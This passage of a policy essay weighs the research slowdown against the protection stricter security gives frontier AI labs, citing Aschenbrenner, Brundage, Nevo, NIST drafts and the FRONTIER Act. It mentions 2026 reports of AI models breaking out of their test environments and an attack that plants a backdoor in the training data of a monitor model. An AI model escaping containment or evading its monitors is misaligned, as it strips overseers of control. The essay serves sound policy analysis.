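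Neither calculation includes harm from misuse. A terrorist group with a stolen model could do great damage without competing for the lead, which favours security even where security would shrink the lead. The calculations also treat every month of lead as equally valuable. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would leave time to make advanced AI safe, for example by spending six more months on alignment research, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. This strengthens the case for protecting a large lead, but only if the leader would spend it on safety.

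### Tightening early or waiting for a crackdown

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to demand extreme security eventually, perhaps only when AI is about to far surpass people. He argues that labs would then lose much more time than if they had tightened security step by step.

Suppose a lab that starts restricting access early loses 3% of its research in the first year, 6% in the second and 10% in the third, or about ten weeks of work in total. A lab that waits loses nothing for two years. In the third year, a crackdown halves its research for six months while staff learn the new rules, then slows it by 10% for the other six. It loses about 16 weeks, and at a worse time. But if the crackdown never comes, the lab that waited loses nothing. On research time alone, starting early is better only if the chance of a crackdown is above about 63%.

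A sudden change would probably go badly, as Cale also warned. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay by a staff member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that researchers would flood the security team with requests for things they couldn't do any useful work without. War on the Rocks also points out that secure data centres take years to build, while models advance within months.

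Events in 2026 partly support Aschenbrenner's forecast. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that a congressman pushed to add containment language to a pending federal bill after the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described secret safety measures and lawmakers' complaints that the administration's strategy was "ad-hoc". OpenAI's delays that summer came largely from moving work already under way.

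However, these reactions were to models that broke out of their test environments, and the government has not imposed a crackdown to protect weights from theft. According to ML Strategies, an executive order of June 2026 states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless calls the resulting arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and noted in October that the administration had not published its framework. A forced tightening seems more likely than it did in 2024, but is far from certain.

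The Apollo Research essay gives labs a more selfish reason to tighten security early. If the government decides to work with only one company, it may prefer one that can already develop AI under tight security. In the payoff table, this would raise a lab's own payoff from tightening.

### "Security doomerism" and the replies to it

Brundage half-jokingly calls people "security doomers" if they think that labs can't protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. He finds this view reasonable but disagrees with it.

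Strict security might destroy the lead it is meant to protect. Brundage describes the costs of some extreme measures as "potentially infinite" because AI research depends on conversation and access. He and Thiergart both think labs rely too heavily on foreign citizens to require a security clearance for everyone.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites research that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had been undergraduates in China, though this figure doesn't show their citizenship or current employer. Harris and Harris consider some of the same people an insider threat, because a large fraction of researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals. They say China also uses US citizens with family or financial ties there. A ban on foreign staff would therefore exclude many honest researchers and still miss some spies.

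It could also reverse the result of the lead model. Suppose the ban slowed the leader by another 5% and raised the rival's speed from 0.7 to 0.75, because some of the researchers went to work for the rival. The lead would then grow at 0.09, compared with 0.15 with no security at all.

Brundage's answer is to concentrate on protecting the weights. A hardened interface can treat foreign and American researchers alike. For methods, Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough, so the lab could vet and monitor them closely. These are convincing arguments against banning foreign staff or requiring clearances for everyone. They are less convincing on how to protect methods, since a lab may not know in advance who will need a detail.

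Aschenbrenner also gives an example of secrecy that he thinks protected a lead. In 1940, Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons, and Szilard eventually persuaded him not to publish the result. German physicists made a faulty measurement of their own and chose heavy water instead, a choice that Aschenbrenner says doomed their bomb project. He may be attributing too much to one unpublished result. But the secrecy was directed at outsiders, so the example fits Szilard's view that scientists inside a project should still talk freely.

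Strict security might also fail, so a lab could accept the slowdown and still lose the weights. Brundage points out that Chinese hackers stole millions of security-clearance applications from the US government, and that the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's closely guarded uranium plant at Natanz. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that China, if it made this its top priority, could probably steal the weights of a human-level AI system despite an all-out private effort to protect them.

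Rivals can also catch up without stealing weights, by hiring staff or using distillation. In October 2026, lawmakers proposed a bill to have NIST write guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). If human-level AI arrives soon, other groups will probably build it less than a year after the first one, according to the Apollo Research essay.

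Imperfect security can still be useful if it makes theft not worth the effort. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a game in which a defender commits to a level of testing and repair, and an attacker sees this before deciding how hard to search for a flaw. The attacker may ignore a flaw that the defender would probably find first or repair soon after a break-in.

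For example, suppose an attack costs 10 units and stolen weights are worth 100 to the attacker. With a 20% chance of success, the attack returns 20 on average and is worth trying. If security cuts the chance to 5%, the attack returns only 5, so the attacker gives up and the risk falls to zero. But a state that values the weights at 1,000 would still expect a return of 50 and go ahead. Partial security can therefore deter criminals and weaker states, but might only delay the most determined attackers.

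The Apollo Research essay argues that keeping out less capable thieves still matters, because a major power that stole a model would also want to keep it from terrorists. Its author expects strict security to slow research a lot, but calls this "a minimal price to pay" for developers of technology that might cause extreme harm. Brundage points out that strong security sometimes works, since nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on an American city. He also notes that DeepSeek's R1 was weaker than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks, even if it did rely partly on distillation.

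Sabotage is a harder objection to answer, because labs need to bring in large amounts of training data and so can restrict incoming traffic much less than outgoing traffic. According to the Apollo Research essay, an attacker could plant a backdoor in the data used to train a monitor, the AI system that checks a more dangerous model. The attacker could then cause a catastrophe without stealing the weights. This risk is a reason to add other protections, but not to leave the weights exposed.

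Security could also make labs less transparent. If fewer people can study a model or discuss a project, fewer can warn the public about it. More secrecy would make it harder for labs to check that rivals are keeping an agreement. This concern applies to public bodies too, since the government has an unpublished framework and secret measures.

A lab can let outsiders inspect its safety and security without publishing its secrets. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* recommends mandatory transparency, even if only government officials see the information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection in ISL2, their second level for protecting methods, and add reviews of staff publications only at ISL4. These measures would help preserve oversight, but inspectors with access to a lab's secrets would become targets for spies.

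### Protecting only the weights and sharing the work

Brundage proposes reducing the slowdown by limiting what labs protect. He doubts that it is feasible for labs to protect most of their algorithmic secrets. Under his plan, weights would leave a data centre only if several parties agreed, and only approved kinds of queries and responses could pass through its cables. Labs would set the balance of "security vs. convenience" according to how sensitive each model was.

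In terms of the lead model, this plan would do little about the steady leak of know-how. It is valuable because it makes weight theft less likely and prevents misuse. Aschenbrenner, who worried more about methods, would probably consider it incomplete. Brundage replies that methods are valuable only because they help make or use better weights, and that doing so also requires computing hardware, which governments can control more easily.

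Brundage also wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing security tools. Suppose a secure fine-tuning interface takes 60 engineer-years to build, and each lab needs another 15 to adapt it. Three labs working separately would need 225 engineer-years, but 105 if they built the interface together and then each adapted it. He also recommends tax credits for chip companies that speed up confidential computing, and a promise from governments to consider such features when they award contracts.

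Sharing tools among labs would reduce engineering costs, but it would reduce researchers' waiting time only if the shared tools were also more convenient. Brundage gives single sign-on as an example of a tool that is both safer and easier to use. However, one flaw in shared software could expose every lab that uses it.

### Building the tools before requiring their use

Under Nevo's plan, the US government would lead a two- to three-year programme to develop the tools for strict security (SL5), and decide later whether labs must use them. Nevo calls this "optionality" and says it doesn't in itself slow AI progress.

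Government agencies would do much of the work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to make existing software safer, and other agencies would fund secure chips. The Defense or Energy Department would first build small facilities that only run finished models, then lead the construction of full-scale ones for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the large facilities and operate them with companies. Intelligence agencies would test the defences every quarter using the methods of a hostile state.

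This greatly improves the case for preparing early. In the example of a crackdown in the third year, suppose preparation slows research by 1% for two years and shortens the worst disruption from six months to two. Preparing would then be worthwhile if the chance of a crackdown were above 15%, compared with 63% for tightening the rules early. The percentages are illustrative, but preparation clearly slows research less than early restrictions, which may turn out to be unnecessary.

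However, having the tools doesn't solve the collective-action problem. Each lab would still prefer its rivals to start using them first, so somebody has to decide when every lab must. Tools that nobody uses may also fit real research badly, a risk that a lab could reduce by having a few teams work with them from the start. The SL5 Task Force plans to build working prototypes and propose joint research with agencies such as DARPA, which would put part of Nevo's plan into practice.

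### Common standards and legal duties in late 2026

A common minimum security standard could solve the problem in the payoff table if it applied to every leading lab and inspectors could check compliance. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued on 30 November that the government must treat lab security as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision".

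The technical standards are still competing drafts. NIST's (2026) programme for a July workshop listed the draft SL5 standard, a RAND standard for SL3 and a federal framework for data centre security in the same session. Thiergart and colleagues call for "productivity-optimised" standards, but the workshop's speakers were not choosing a single standard for labs to adopt.

NIST has also drafted security guidance for AI data centres and accepted comments on it until 25 September. The guidance is voluntary, though the government may later include it in contracts, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The draft leaves out staff and physical security, so it doesn't cover some of the measures that affect researchers most. A broader standard for managing frontier AI risks is being developed with support from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry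 group, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, which METR (2025), an AI evaluation group, quotes as going beyond best practice. This promise is common, but people can disagree about how much security it requires.

In the United States, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further. It would require large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of their weights, and to hire an independent auditor every year. It would count a theft of weights as a critical safety incident. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements, under rulemaking authority that Rep. Trahan's office describes as "narrow" in its *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill was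 introduced in July and was still pending in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page.

Smaller proposals would provide information rather than set a minimum security standard. A House bill described by Cybersecurity Dive would have government auditors examine how well labs protect weights, and would renew a law that lets companies share information about threats without antitrust concerns. Another bill, covered by ExecutiveGov, would have the National Security Agency write a guide to protecting AI systems. Both could make security cheaper, but a lab that tightened its rules alone would still fall behind its competitors.

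Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests a useful test for such rules: they should not systematically disadvantage more cautious labs. The FRONTIER Act could fail this test if the Commerce Department set a low minimum. A lab that promised little security could then legally move faster than one that promised strict security and had to keep its promise. A high minimum would remove much of that advantage, but would impose a larger slowdown and could not bind labs in China.

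The law would also take time to work. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the minimum requirements would be due around July, and existing labs would have until January 2028 to publish their frameworks. Until then, each lab would still decide how much risk to take within the limits of federal law.
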